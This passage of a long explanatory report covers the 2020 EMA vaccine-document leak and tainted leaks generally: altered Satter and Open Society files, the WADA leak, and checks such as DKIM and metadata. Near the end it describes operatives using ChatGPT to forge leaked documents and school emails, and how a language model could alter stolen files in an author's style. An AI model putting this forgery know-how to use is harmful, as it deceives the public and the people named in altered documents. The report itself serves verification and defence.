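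EMA's account does not include the numbers. The BMJ asked regulators and companies what percentage of intact RNA they considered acceptable, and none of them would say. The British regulator replied that the limits were commercially confidential. The American regulator referred the journal to its guidance and its review of the vaccine, which do not contain the figure, and then to Pfizer. Health Canada disclosed the most, confirming that the commercial batches had had reduced integrity, that Pfizer had investigated the cause and changed its process, and that the Canadian, American and European regulators had then found no remaining concern. This confirms the main point of the leaked emails from a source outside the leak, so the evidence that RNA integrity fell does not depend on whether the perpetrators tampered with the emails.

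EMA told the journal that the amounts of broken mRNA, and of any protein that cells might make from it, were too low to pose a safety risk. It did not comment on how the fragments might affect efficacy. Steve Pascolo, an mRNA researcher in Zurich whom Patnaik and Hordijk interviewed, saw no serious problem with safety or efficacy. He pointed out that BioNTech's early trials had produced immune responses with one microgram of RNA, and that the approved dose contains 30. A dose has roughly 23 micrograms of whole RNA at 78 per cent integrity and about 16.5 at 55 per cent. Both amounts are far above one microgram, which makes a serious loss of efficacy less likely but does not rule it out, because an immune response is not the same as protection from disease.

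Some of the questions in the emails were still open when the vaccine was approved. EMA wrote in its report that cells would probably not make proteins from the fragments, but that without experimental data it could not reach "a definitive conclusion". After approval, the company had to analyse the fragments further and review the limits for RNA integrity. EMA's *Assessment report on the annual renewal of the conditional marketing authorisation* (2021) lists both tasks as unfinished that October. The company had sent its data in August, and EMA was assessing them and had further questions. In May the company had met a separate requirement to prove that the factory process gave consistent results. EMA was right that the manufacturer had dealt with the fall in integrity, but the work on the fragments was not finished.

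Barbara Mintzes, an expert on drug regulation at the University of Sydney, asked Patnaik and Hordijk why questions about production quality had become public only through a leak. The two reporters suggest that openness about such exchanges might have made the emails less damaging. It would at least have given journalists in January something to compare the emails with. But regulators guarded the percentages most closely, and EMA would have had to persuade or overrule the companies to release them.

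### Pressure to approve quickly

The French newspaper Le Monde obtained 19 emails dated 10 to 25 November and found signs of political pressure in five of them, according to L'Indipendente's *Un’inchiesta di Le Monde svela le pressioni subite dall’Ema* (2021). In one, dated 19 November, an EMA official described a phone call with a European commissioner. Patnaik and Hordijk quote the official as describing the atmosphere as "rather tense" and "at times even a bit unpleasant". The official took the call as a hint of what EMA could expect if it failed to meet the Commission's expectations, whether or not they were realistic.

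Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed*, which relies on Le Monde, has "sometimes even a little unpleasant" instead, most likely because the English email was translated into French and back. Small differences between published versions of a leaked email are therefore poor evidence of tampering.

Follow the Money reported on another message from the same day, or possibly another part of the same message. NL Times' *EMA pressured to approve first Covid vaccine quickly* (2021) names the message's author as Noel Wathion, EMA's deputy director, who warned colleagues of "political fallout" for the Commission if the EU approved the vaccine much later than Britain and the US. Patnaik and Hordijk, who do not name the official, add that the Commission would not accept even a gap of several weeks. The official expected EMA to be "in the middle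 of a storm" and wondered whose support it could count on.

The Commission wanted approval quickly because EU law lets member states use unauthorised medicines temporarily in an emergency, and it did not want each country to issue its own permit. It had also promised to deliver vaccines to all EU citizens at the same time. On 19 November its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said publicly that EMA could approve both the Pfizer-BioNTech and the Moderna vaccine by the end of the year. The next day an EMA official noted that both still had issues, and that it was unclear whether these could be resolved in time "whilst not compromising the robustness of the review". On 22 November an official told Commission staff that the agency was speeding up as much as it could, but that the scientific review also had to be as robust as possible.

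These emails, like the ones about RNA, can support opposite conclusions. One reading is that officials were under political pressure to meet a deadline, and another is that they resisted it and told the Commission so in writing. Both are accurate but incomplete. When the vaccine was approved in December, EMA denied that anyone outside had pressed it to speed up, according to Citeline's *Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Wins EU Approval*, but its officials' own emails contradict that. In January, the Commission made the narrower claim that the discussions had never interfered with the integrity of EMA's work, L'Indipendente reports.

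EMA brought its decision forward from 29 to 21 December, which BioWorld described at the time as bowing to public and political pressure. Patnaik and Hordijk point out, however, that the EU approved the vaccine later than Britain and the US, which suggests that EMA took time to resolve its questions. The gap was nearly three weeks with Britain and ten days with the US. Neither fact settles whether the review was thorough, because an agency can finish a week early by holding extra meetings, as EMA did in December, and one that finishes late can still have skipped something.

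Urgency affected how much evidence the European Medicines Agency (EMA) required before approval, as the rules for a conditional authorisation allow. According to its assessment report, EMA accepted the commercial batches as comparable enough to the trial batches "given the pandemic situation", on condition that the company supplied more data later. This complicates the agency's statement that it based its recommendations on the scientific evidence "and nothing else".

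According to the Dutch Ministry of Health, Follow the Money said it could not tell from its documents whether EMA had left any questions unanswered, or whether pressure from the Commission had changed the length of the review. To find out, a journalist would need the papers from December, when the inspectors reported, the company explained itself to the specialists and the committee made its decision.

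## Did the leak reduce trust in the vaccine?

In the Netherlands, the leak seems to have had little immediate effect on trust in the vaccine. However, the surveys that showed people becoming more willing to be vaccinated took place before the press reported what was in the documents, so they are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A small group of vaccine opponents took an interest in the leak, and some were still using it more than a year later.

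### The Dutch government's assessment

The paper on the leak that the health ministry released, *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet* (roughly, "EMA hack and leak not undermining Dutch trust in vaccines for now"), also assessed how the Dutch public had reacted. It reported that the leak had reached the Dutch news without causing much of a stir. Conspiracy theorists, virus sceptics and activists eagerly shared reports that the European Commission had put pressure on EMA, but by late January those reports were already giving way to other stories. Outside these circles hardly anyone paid attention, even after Follow the Money published its article on 22 January. The paper gave no counts of posts or readers, so this is the analyst's informed impression rather than a measurement.

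The sceptics often shared messages about the hack without attaching the stolen documents, so few ordinary readers are likely to have seen the hostile titles and rearranged screenshots that EMA complained about. CCDCOE writes that disinformation campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines later used the altered documents, but in the Netherlands the story of political pressure seems to have reached more people than the documents did.

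The choice of forums may help to explain this. Mirko Gatto, the head of Yarix, told Patnaik and Hordijk that opponents of vaccines would have gone somewhere like Twitter, because they want to reach as many people as possible and a black market has too small an audience. Most people who heard about the leak probably did so through journalists, who had chosen what to quote and often passed on EMA's warning. RIVM (2021), the Dutch public health institute, compiled a news list on 21 January that includes an article from a website for family doctors. The article's headline already described the documents as manipulated.

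The government paper names no author. One footnote cites a weekly internet monitoring report by the NCTV, the Dutch national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, so the NCTV may have written the paper. The author could also be an analyst at the health ministry who received the report. Until March 2021 the NCTV sent these reports to partners such as municipal policy officers, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament.

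The analyst thought it was too early to say that the leak had had no effect, because the hackers had published only part of what they stole, and people who leak stolen documents often time the release for the greatest impact. The paper treats the AstraZeneca vaccine's approval, which came on 29 January, as imminent, and the analyst saw the approval as a perfect opportunity for more disinformation.

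It is unclear whether the hackers released anything more. When the story returned to the news in March, *The EMA covid-19 data leak* drew on the November emails about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and did not mention a new batch about AstraZeneca's.

### Surveys that ended too early

The analyst cited recent research showing that more Dutch people wanted to be vaccinated, and several surveys found the same. NL Times' *15 percent of Dutch say they will not get a Covid-19 vaccine* (2021) reports a steady rise in willingness across Ipsos polls, and DutchNews' *Dutch more willing to be vaccinated against coronavirus, 75% say yes* (2021) gives the size of the January sample. The polling firm I&O Research found even greater willingness, according to NL Times' *79% of Dutch support lockdown extension; 82% will get Covid vaccine* (2021). RIVM's *Expressions of doubt and concern in relation to COVID-19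 vaccination* (2021) includes two larger surveys.

| Survey | Date | Participants | Willing to be vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Reported 5 January 2021 | 1,000 | 75%, up from 69% in mid-December and 66% in mid-November |
| RIVM behavioural survey | 30 December–3 January | About 51,000 | 80%, up from 62% in an earlier round |
| RIVM trend study | 5–11 January | 5,000 | 75%, up from 48% in November |
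| I&O Research | Reported 12 January | 2,193 | 82% |

All four surveys had ended by 12 January, the day EMA confirmed that stolen documents were online. The first articles about the documents' contents appeared three days later. The surveys show what people thought before they could have read about the leak, so the rise in willingness is not evidence that they were unconcerned by it. The analyst also cited a University of Amsterdam article of 21 January, but that came out a day before Follow the Money's story.

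RIVM's researchers also finished their interviews just before the news came out. For *Corona Gedragsunit, verdiepende interviews* (2021), they spoke between 11 and 14 January with 60 people who did not want the vaccine, had doubts or had not thought about it yet. A story about a rushed approval might have swayed these people, and the researchers could have asked them about it directly in a second round of interviews two weeks later.

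In *Verkenning factoren van invloed op deelname aan COVID-19 vaccinatie*, dated 12 January 2021, RIVM noted that people who trust the quality control of vaccines are more willing to be vaccinated. The leaked emails were about that quality control, so there was good reason to ask whether the leak reduced trust. The link is only a correlation, and people who already want a vaccine may also be more ready to trust whoever checks it.

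Later figures are reassuring. According to NL Times' *More than 70% Dutch population confident in Covid jabs* (2021), a study by the national statistics office, CBS, found that 72 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women had a positive opinion of the vaccines. This is slightly lower than the January results, but the two are hard to compare because CBS asked a different question. A separate RIVM survey asked about each brand, and 81 per cent said they would accept Pfizer's vaccine, the highest share, followed by 74 per cent for Moderna's. Most of the leaked material concerned Pfizer's vaccine, so any lasting damage was too small to push its acceptance below that of other brands, though the figure might have been higher without the leak.

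All these figures are Dutch. The leak also made news in France, Germany and Italy, and people there may have reacted differently.

### Too much other news

Even with a perfectly timed survey, it would have been hard to isolate the effect of the leak, because other events could also have changed people's trust in the vaccine. The Dutch vaccination campaign began on 6 January, and the first injections gave undecided people a reason to think again. *Omgevingsanalyse COVID-19*, the health ministry's (Ministerie van VWS) summary of press and social media, does not mention the leak in the edition that ends at noon on 15 January. That edition covers the expected fall of the Dutch government, a possible curfew, the spread of the British variant and a quarrel with family doctors over who would be vaccinated first. Belgium was investigating the death of an 82-year-old five days after a Pfizer injection,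 and the Dutch side-effects centre had received about 100 reports, two of them of severe allergic reactions.

The 15 January edition closed just as the first articles about the emails were coming out, so the leak's absence from it proves little. Two weeks later, the news was still about other things. Ministerie van VWS recorded a dispute over AstraZeneca's deliveries and a breach of the systems that the regional health services used for coronavirus testing. People wrote to the ministry to ask whether their own data had leaked, and a few said they no longer wanted to be tested. This shows that a leak can change what people are willing to do, but the testing breach involved their own data rather than a regulator's emails about RNA.

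If trust in EMA fell in March, reports of blood clots after AstraZeneca vaccination are a far more likely cause than the leaked emails, which were four months old and about the Pfizer vaccine. The BMJ published its article on the leak on 10 March, and The Independent reported on the emails in Lovett's *European regulator raised concern over quality of early Pfizer vaccine batches*. Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March after the clotting reports, and the Netherlands, Germany, France and Italy followed within days.

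Small polls can also miss a small effect. When 75 per cent of 1,000 people say they want a vaccine, the usual margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, and about 3.8 points for the change between two such polls. If one Dutch adult in twenty heard about the leak and a fifth of them decided against vaccination because of it, willingness would fall by one point, or roughly 140,000 people, and Ipsos would probably not have noticed. A survey as large as RIVM's, with 51,000 people, could detect a one-point change but couldn't show what caused it.

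A better test would survey the same people before and after the news and ask what, if anything, they had heard about the leak. It would also ask about trust in EMA and in each vaccine, because willingness to be vaccinated is a poor substitute: people can think less of the authorities and still want the injection. In RIVM's behavioural survey, the share of people who approved of the government's handling of the pandemic fell from 58 to 45 per cent between November and the new year, while willingness to be vaccinated rose sharply.

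Comparing people who had heard of the leak with those who had not would still be misleading, because people who distrust vaccines are more likely to come across such stories. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a leaked document, but such an experiment measures the effect of reading the document, not how many people would have found it.

### What became of the documents

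The people who used the leak in its first months mostly told their audience that EMA disputed the documents. Even RT, the Russian state broadcaster, did so. RT's *Hacked emails allegedly detail how EU drug regulator was pressured*, which relies on Le Monde, reported EMA's claim of tampering, quoted the Commission's denial at length, and mentioned that Pfizer had apparently agreed to make the necessary changes. The slant comes in the last paragraph, which could unsettle readers without any altered document because it links both mRNA vaccines to "numerous reports" of adverse effects, a subject unrelated to the emails.

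Patnaik and Hordijk quoted EMA's description of the alterations in February, and The BMJ reported it in March. A much later article in The Defender, published some time after February 2022, left out this warning. The Defender is the newsletter of Children's Health Defense, an American group that campaigns against vaccines. The group's long-time chairman, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., became US health secretary in 2025. The article also credits the website Trial Site News with first reporting on the documents, although European newspapers had done so in January 2021.

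The Defender quotes the emails at length, and many of the quotations match those that other journalists published. But it reports the fall in RNA integrity and omits the recovery that an official described two days later. It also names Ursula von der Leyen as the commissioner in the tense phone call, although the email as quoted refers only to "the commissioner".

The article's most serious charge, that regulators lowered the required level of RNA integrity instead of having the product improved, is half right. A leaked slide lists new minimum levels, including 50 per cent for vaccine in storage, the same figure as in the Commission's purchasing contract. But the manufacturers also changed the production process, which raised integrity again.

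The slide reads "we are revising the RNA integrity specification", and The Defender added "the EMA" in square brackets after "we". The addition is probably wrong, because the presentations in the leak came from Pfizer and BioNTech, and a manufacturer normally proposes such limits for the regulator to accept or reject. Readers would conclude from it that the regulator had lowered its own standard. An error like this can mislead as much as anything the hackers are known to have added, and no warning from EMA in January 2021 could have prevented it.

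Opponents of the vaccine also had a much larger supply of documents by then. A US court had ordered the Food and Drug Administration to release some 300,000 pages of its Pfizer files, at about 50,000 pages a month. These "Pfizer Papers" were unrelated to the EMA leak. EDMO (2022), a European network that studies disinformation, summarises a study of 35,000 Dutch-language tweets about them by researchers from Bellingcat, the University of Leuven and other organisations. The researchers found that attention came in short bursts after articles on conspiracy websites, and even viral articles stopped circulating after a day or two. Much of the supposed news came from older Pfizer documents of 2020 and 2021. The Defender similarly presented the EMA emails as a fresh revelation.

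Critics in official positions seem to have used the leak less. When three members of the European Parliament challenged EMA about the mRNA vaccines in late 2021, they relied on a different BMJ investigation, into a contractor that ran trial sites in Texas. RAPS's *EMA responds to MEPs’ inquiry on COVID vaccines, data integrity concerns* does not mention the stolen emails.

The dispute over RNA integrity continued after the leak. Officialema's *EMA Transparency Scandal* reports that in February 2025 more than 1,000 EU citizens demanded EMA's unredacted manufacturing files for both mRNA vaccines, including the limits and test results for RNA integrity. The campaigners were mainly worried about DNA residues, and they based their request on EU transparency law without citing the leak. That August, EMA reposted redacted documents it had released before, and the campaigners threatened to sue. It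 is unclear whether anyone has used the stolen emails in court, but official files would help a claimant more because EMA could not dismiss them as manipulated.

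## How do operations that alter stolen documents work?

An altered leak begins with an ordinary theft of documents. The thieves, or whoever receives the documents from them, change a few or add false ones. They then publish these among the genuine files, so that readers who recognise the genuine material trust the rest. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital attacks on journalists and activists, named the technique in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). It defines a tainted leak as the "deliberate seeding of false information within a larger set of authentically stolen data".

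Both parts of the method are older than hacking. *Kompromat* is the Russian word for private material used to embarrass an opponent, and *dezinformatsiya* includes spreading forged documents. Citizen Lab considered the combination of forgery and computer espionage new. According to CyberScoop, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, warned in late 2015 that adversaries would often change electronic information instead of simply stealing it.

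### David Satter's report

David Satter is an American journalist who investigated whether Russia's security service was involved in the 1999 apartment bombings. Russia banned him in 2013. In October 2016 he received two emails that looked like security warnings from Google and said that a stranger had his password. He clicked the button to change the password and typed it into a fake Google page. Because he had temporarily switched off two-step verification, the attackers needed only the password. Google's records show a login soon afterwards from the Romanian server that hosted the fake page.

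On 22 October CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hacktivists, posted several of Satter's documents on its blog. Citizen Lab found signs of tampering in only one, a report Satter had written for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that gives grants abroad. It described a project at Radio Liberty, the US government's broadcaster to the region, that published investigative articles in Russian. The report listed 14 of these articles, on history, economics and politics.

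The forgers changed the stolen report to describe a much larger project that did not exist. They removed references to Radio Liberty, so that the articles no longer seemed to come from one broadcaster, and cut a note about a translator that would have contradicted the new story. They also deleted a remark about the risks of writing "without the protection of a full time job". Then they added ten articles to the list, most about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin, and adjusted the dates and totals to fit. Several were by Alexei Navalny, the opposition politician and anti-corruption campaigner. The altered report appeared to show that Satter was paying Russian journalists and activists to attack their government.

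Almost all the added articles were real, and a reader who looked them up would have found that the authors and subjects were right. The forgers invented the connection between the articles and Satter's money, and no public source could confirm or refute that connection.

A stranger addition described an article by the journalist Elena Vinogradova that the newspaper Vedomosti was supposedly going to publish on 24 or 25 October, a few days after CyberBerkut's post. The forgers may have learned about it by spying on someone else. But Citizen Lab could not find the article, so the forgers may equally have invented it or guessed wrong.

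The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti cited the document as evidence of "over 20" articles meant to discredit Putin, a figure that depended on the forged list. RIA Novosti and Sputnik Radio also carried claims that the CIA was trying to start a revolution in Russia. Other Russian-language outlets wrote that Satter had ordered the articles by Navalny's foundation.

Satter gave Citizen Lab the original report, so its researchers could compare the two versions passage by passage and identify exactly what had changed. They could not tell from the comparison who had made the changes or how the report got from Satter's inbox to CyberBerkut. The fake login page led them to a phishing campaign with 218 targets in at least 39 countries. The campaign's web addresses resembled those of APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence, but Citizen Lab found no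 conclusive evidence linking the operation to a particular Russian agency.

### The same files, leaked twice

A year earlier, in November 2015, CyberBerkut had published altered documents from the Open Society Foundations, the grantmaking network that George Soros founded. The forgery came to light because a website called DC Leaks later published some of the same documents unaltered. The magazine Foreign Policy noticed the differences. Citizen Lab confirmed them, found more, and obtained the originals from the foundations' IT staff.

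The changes again made Navalny's Foundation for Fighting Corruption look like a recipient of foreign money. The forgers added a row for it to a budget and its name to a list of groups due to receive support. A third document showed the foundation receiving money through the Russian payment service Yandex. The forgers also added three Russian media outlets, including Vedomosti, to the strategy paper.

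The forgers made small mistakes. The row they added to the budget has a sum of money in the approval date column, and the strategy paper has "an" before the plural "news sites". A careful reader might have noticed either mistake, but real office documents contain plenty of similar errors, so neither would have been strong evidence of tampering without the originals.

### A scale of tampering

Both cases involve altered text, but someone who leaks documents can also mislead without changing a word, or can skip the theft and write the whole document. The possibilities form a rough scale:

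| What the leaker does | Example |
|---|---|
| Releases complete, authentic documents | The Open Society documents on DC Leaks |
| Releases a selection of authentic documents | The other Satter documents on CyberBerkut's blog |
| Rearranges or retitles authentic items | The EMA emails |
| Alters the text | Satter's report and the Open Society budget |
| Forges a whole document | The "leaks" that Russian operatives made with ChatGPT in 2026 |

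The European Medicines Agency (EMA) leak belongs in the middle because the agency concluded that individual emails were authentic but had been rearranged and retitled. An email with added text would belong one step further down, but the agency has published no example of one.

The scale measures how much the leaker changed the documents, not how badly they mislead readers. A genuine email published without its reply can mislead readers more than a clumsy forgery. "Complete" describes only the individual document, since outsiders rarely know what else the thieves took but didn't release.

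A real operation may fit several steps at once. In 2016 hackers calling themselves "Fancy Bears" published athletes' medical records from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport. They had used a stolen login to enter a Rio Olympics account that the International Olympic Committee administered. The records were therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take a banned substance for a medical condition. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers presented the athletes as a "list of doping addicts" and that WADA had confirmed the files were genuine.

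By early October WADA was less sure that the leaked data was accurate. In a statement reproduced in the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016), it said that not all the data in the hackers' PDF files matched its own records. It was still examining how much was wrong, and it asked athletes to report any errors they found. Asking athletes was a sensible way to check the data, because each knew their own medical history and could compare it with the leaked version without seeing anyone else's.

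WADA did not say whether the differences were deliberate. The hackers might have falsified entries, or made mistakes when they copied records from a database into PDF files. When the US Department of Justice charged seven Russian military intelligence officers in October 2018, it said that the group had published selected items, often in a way that "did not accurately reflect their original form", a description that fits both explanations. Officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) said more plainly that some WADA documents had been altered, and that the leaks exposed private data about 250 athletes from almost 30 countries.

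WADA first called the leaked files genuine and then found discrepancies, while EMA first said its files had been manipulated and then softened that claim. A victim's first statement is therefore weak evidence of whether leaked files were altered, since it often comes before anyone has compared them with the originals.

Journalists also influence what reaches the public. According to the 2018 indictment, quoted in emptywheel's *A Tale of Two GRU Indictments* (2018), some reporters asked the hackers for exclusive stories and were promised them. One tried to get first refusal on all future leaks and suggested keywords for searching the stolen files. A reporter who does this can quote the files accurately and still let the hackers choose which material to release.

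### Why a small change is hard to answer

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, described tainted leaks as "fakes in a forest of facts" in a press release from the Munk School of Global Affairs. The genuine files make the fakes harder to find. If one of 50 files is false and a reporter checks five at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that all five are genuine. The reporter may then trust the other 45, although the check has barely reduced the chance that one of them is false.

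A forger has most reason to alter the most damaging document, which is also the one a good reporter would check first. But that document is often confidential and hard to check, and the information around the false passage may be correct. Stolen private papers also appeal to readers because they seem to show what people say when they think nobody is listening. Readers who distrust an organisation's public statements may trust a supposed private email more, even if its only source is an anonymous thief.

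The victim has to prove that the document was altered, and the best proof is the original. Publishing the original can expose patients, sources or commercial secrets that the thieves left out of their version. Citizen Lab notes that victims may be unable, unwilling or forbidden to publish it. Even a successful denial draws attention to the rest of the stolen files, which are real and may be embarrassing.

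Other people named in the documents are in an even weaker position. Navalny could deny receiving money from the Open Society Foundations, but he did not have its budget and could not make the organization release it. People in that position may not know which parts of the document are false, apart from what it says about them.

An organisation can reduce the problem by publishing only the changed lines beside the original ones, or by showing both versions to an outsider who is competent to compare them and whom sceptics will believe. Satter and the Open Society Foundations went to Citizen Lab for this comparison. The process can take months. CyberBerkut published Satter's altered report in October 2016, and Citizen Lab published its comparison the following May.

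An altered document is harder to deny than a wholly forged one. The organization it was stolen from can't just say "we never wrote this", because it would have to concede that most of the text is genuine, and it may have to release the secret original to prove what was changed. Changing one paragraph of a stolen file may therefore be more effective than inventing a document.

### How to check a leak

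The most reliable way to check whether a leaked document was altered is to compare it with the original. People other than the victim may have the original. An email has at least one recipient, and the company and foreign regulators may also have copies of a regulator's report. The same confidentiality rules often bind all of them, but they can sometimes confirm the underlying fact without releasing the document, as Health Canada did with the fall in RNA integrity.

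Emails may carry a digital signature. Under a standard called DKIM, the sending server calculates a short code from the message's text and some of its headers, such as the sender and date, and signs it with a secret key. The sender's organisation publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If someone changes a number in the signed text, the check fails.

A valid digital signature is strong evidence that the signed parts of a message are unchanged, but it doesn't prove who typed the message or show whether the leaker left out the reply. An invalid signature is weaker evidence of tampering, because mailing lists and file conversion can also break signatures. Many internal emails have no signature because they never pass through the server that signs outgoing mail. Organisations also replace their keys, so a checker may need an old public key that is no longer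 online.

Some security experts think DKIM signatures help thieves too much. The signatures were meant to fight spam, but they also let blackmailers prove that stolen emails are real. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in 2020 that Google should regularly publish its old secret keys. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old message, so the signature would no longer prove that the message was real. Journalists would also lose one of their best tools for verifying leaked emails.

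Files also contain metadata, such as the author's name, the software used and the times of creation and editing. In June 2016 a hacker persona called Guccifer 2.0 released a Democratic Party document whose metadata listed the last editor, in Russian letters, as Felix Edmundovich, the first names of the founder of the Soviet secret police. This showed that somebody had handled the file after the theft, but not whether they had changed the text. The name could have been a joke or a false trail. Metadata is easy to edit, and opening and saving a file can change it.

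Neither of these technical checks works on a screenshot. A screenshot of an email shows the words but not the full headers or the signature, and a screenshot of a report lacks the report's metadata. CyberBerkut posted the altered Satter report as screenshots, and the EMA leakers also used them. A leaker may only want to hide their own traces, but a screenshot still leaves a reporter with only the content to check. The reporter can check whether the meetings took place, whether the people held those jobs and whether the numbers agree with other records, but a forger who works from genuine files will get most of this right.

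### Do leaks change opinions, and do corrections work?

The 2016 US election is the most studied case of hack-and-leak, and researchers still disagree about its effect. The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that stolen emails probably harmed Hillary Clinton, partly through the televised debates. In the third debate the moderator quoted from a stolen speech in which Clinton dreamed of "open trade and open borders", but left out the end of the sentence, which was about energy. Using survey data, Jamieson found that people who had watched the last two debates were more likely than people who had not to think that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private.

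This is suggestive, but people who watch debates differ from those who don't, and statistical adjustments can only partly allow for this. News coverage is easier to measure, but its effects are also hard to isolate. Duncan Watts and David Rothschild (2017), in *Don't Blame the Election on Fake News*, examined the front page of The New York Times over the last 69 days of the campaign. In six days it carried as many stories about Clinton's emails as it did about all policy issues in the whole period. Those six days followed the FBI's announcement that it was examining more emails connected to Clinton's private server, which was a separate matter from the stolen emails. Many voters probably did not distinguish between the two, and a simple count of stories cannot separate their effects.

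Citizen Lab cited research suggesting that denying a rumour can help it spread, because people become more familiar with it. Later experiments suggest this danger is smaller. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and corrected false claims on 52 issues. They chose politically divisive issues, where a correction seemed most likely to strengthen the false belief, but found no correction that did so.

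The wording of a warning also matters. Clayton, Blair, Busam and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed headlines to about 3,000 Americans. Without a label, 29 per cent of participants considered the false headlines accurate. A "Disputed" label reduced this to 19 per cent and a "Rated false" label to 16 per cent. Some participants instead saw a general warning about misleading articles, which reduced belief in the false headlines by less and also reduced belief in true ones.

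EMA's announcement that "some" emails had been manipulated resembles the general warning, since readers could not tell which emails it meant. If the result carries over to leaks, the announcement would have reduced trust in the authentic emails too. But a headline is much simpler than a 900-page leak, and the participants in these experiments saw the correction with the claim or soon after it, while Satter's readers waited seven months.

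A fast response may have slowed reporting on files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Someone published the files two days before the French presidential runoff of May 2017, and the campaign announced almost immediately that some were fake. The French electoral authority advised the media not to pass on the contents and warned of possible legal consequences. Citizen Lab thought this discouraged journalists from rushing to report on the files. Macron won easily, but he was already well ahead in the polls, so his victory does not show that the response worked.

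After the vote, campaign staff said they had planted false documents to waste the intruders' time. This can slow a thief down, but it also puts false documents in the victim's own archive. If the campaign later needed to prove that a leaked email was genuine, its admission that it planted false ones would count against it.

### The case for publishing, and false claims of manipulation

Stolen documents can contain information that the public ought to have. The EMA emails revealed political pressure that the agency had denied. The WADA leak revealed that the British cyclist Bradley Wiggins had received exemptions to take a powerful corticosteroid before major races. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee concluded that his team had stayed within the rules but crossed an ethical line by using the drug to improve performance. Wiggins and the team denied this. Without the theft, the public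 would probably not have debated whether such exemptions were too easy to get.

Governments can also argue that a leak serves the public interest while denying involvement in it. Tripwire's *The WADA Hack of Olympic Athletes' Medical Data* quotes Putin as disapproving of the hackers but saying they had helped reveal that apparently healthy athletes took banned medicines. The remark was partly true, since the leaked exemptions were real, but he left out that they gave the athletes permission. A leak can be in the public interest and still be part of a hostile operation, so an editor has to consider the two separately.

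Officials have an incentive to call an inconvenient leak manipulated. When asked about a stolen email in October 2016, Donna Brazile, then the interim chair of the Democratic National Committee, said she had seen many "doctored" ones. That month, the security researcher Robert Graham explained how anyone could check the signatures on the leaked emails. In March 2017 Brazile acknowledged sharing possible questions or topics with Clinton's campaign before a televised event, and called it a mistake.

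Such denials can work. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation preserved more support than apologising or staying silent. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video. Leaked emails are written evidence, and screenshots of them are especially easy to dispute.

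A victim's claim that leaked documents were altered deserves more trust when it is specific enough to be disproved. For example, anyone who obtains another copy of the budget can check the claim that "the row for Navalny's foundation is not in our budget." It is much harder to disprove that "some documents are not in their original form," which would be true even if a leaker had only cropped one screenshot. A vague claim may still be honest, but journalists should keep asking which document the victim means.

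### Forged leaks made with ChatGPT

AI models have made documents easier to forge. In October 2026 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Russian operation in Latin America that it called Dark Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, that the operatives used the chatbot to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims prompted fact-checks and official denials.

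Forgery was a small part of the work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. The reports are therefore an unreliable measure of success, though OpenAI checked some of the claims against what had appeared publicly.

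The operation's most successful forgery was a set of emails to schools in Peru. The emails appeared to come from an education authority and told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement collaborated with the Nazis and killed Poles. At least one school did so, and news articles about it led a Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* reports that the fraud came to light only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry. Schools in Ecuador received similar false instructions.

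By then the reporters were writing about a real event, so confirming that it had happened would not have exposed the forged email that led to it. The school would have exposed the forgery if it had phoned the education authority.

Lautman (2026) points out in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that OpenAI rated Dark Clark at five on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. In 2024, none of the operations OpenAI had found scored above two, according to The Record, but a single case does not establish a trend. The rating also covers the whole operation rather than the fake leaks alone, and much of the operation's reach came from the school events and the newspapers that reported them.

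Chinese operatives have also forged documents, in their case to deceive social media companies. In February 2026 CyberScoop reported on a ChatGPT user whose uploaded reports described a campaign against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* adds that the user described making false US county court records to get the companies to remove dissidents' accounts. Such a forgery only has to persuade one moderator with little time to check it, rather than the public or journalists.

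So far these are invented documents, but the greater risk for an organisation like EMA may be that attackers use AI to alter files they have actually stolen. In 2017 Citizen Lab argued that only a well-resourced group could sort through mail in more than a dozen languages and alter selected documents quickly. A language model can now do much of that reading, find the passage where a change would do most damage and write the insertion in the author's style. It would probably also have put the sum of money in the right column of the Open Society budget and removed the stray "an", although comparison with the originals would still have exposed the changes.

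## What happened in the phishing campaign against the vaccine cold chain?

The theft of documents for an altered leak can begin with a deceptive email, as it did with David Satter and, reportedly, with EMA. In September 2020, some weeks before intruders seem to have entered EMA's network, someone sent similar emails to companies connected with the cold chain. The emails asked for a price quotation and led to a fake login. IBM's security researchers reported the emails on 3 December, six days before EMA disclosed its breach. They did not know who had sent them or whether anyone had given away a password. They suspected a state, but the evidence they published fits ordinary fraud at least as well.

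### A programme for buying refrigerators

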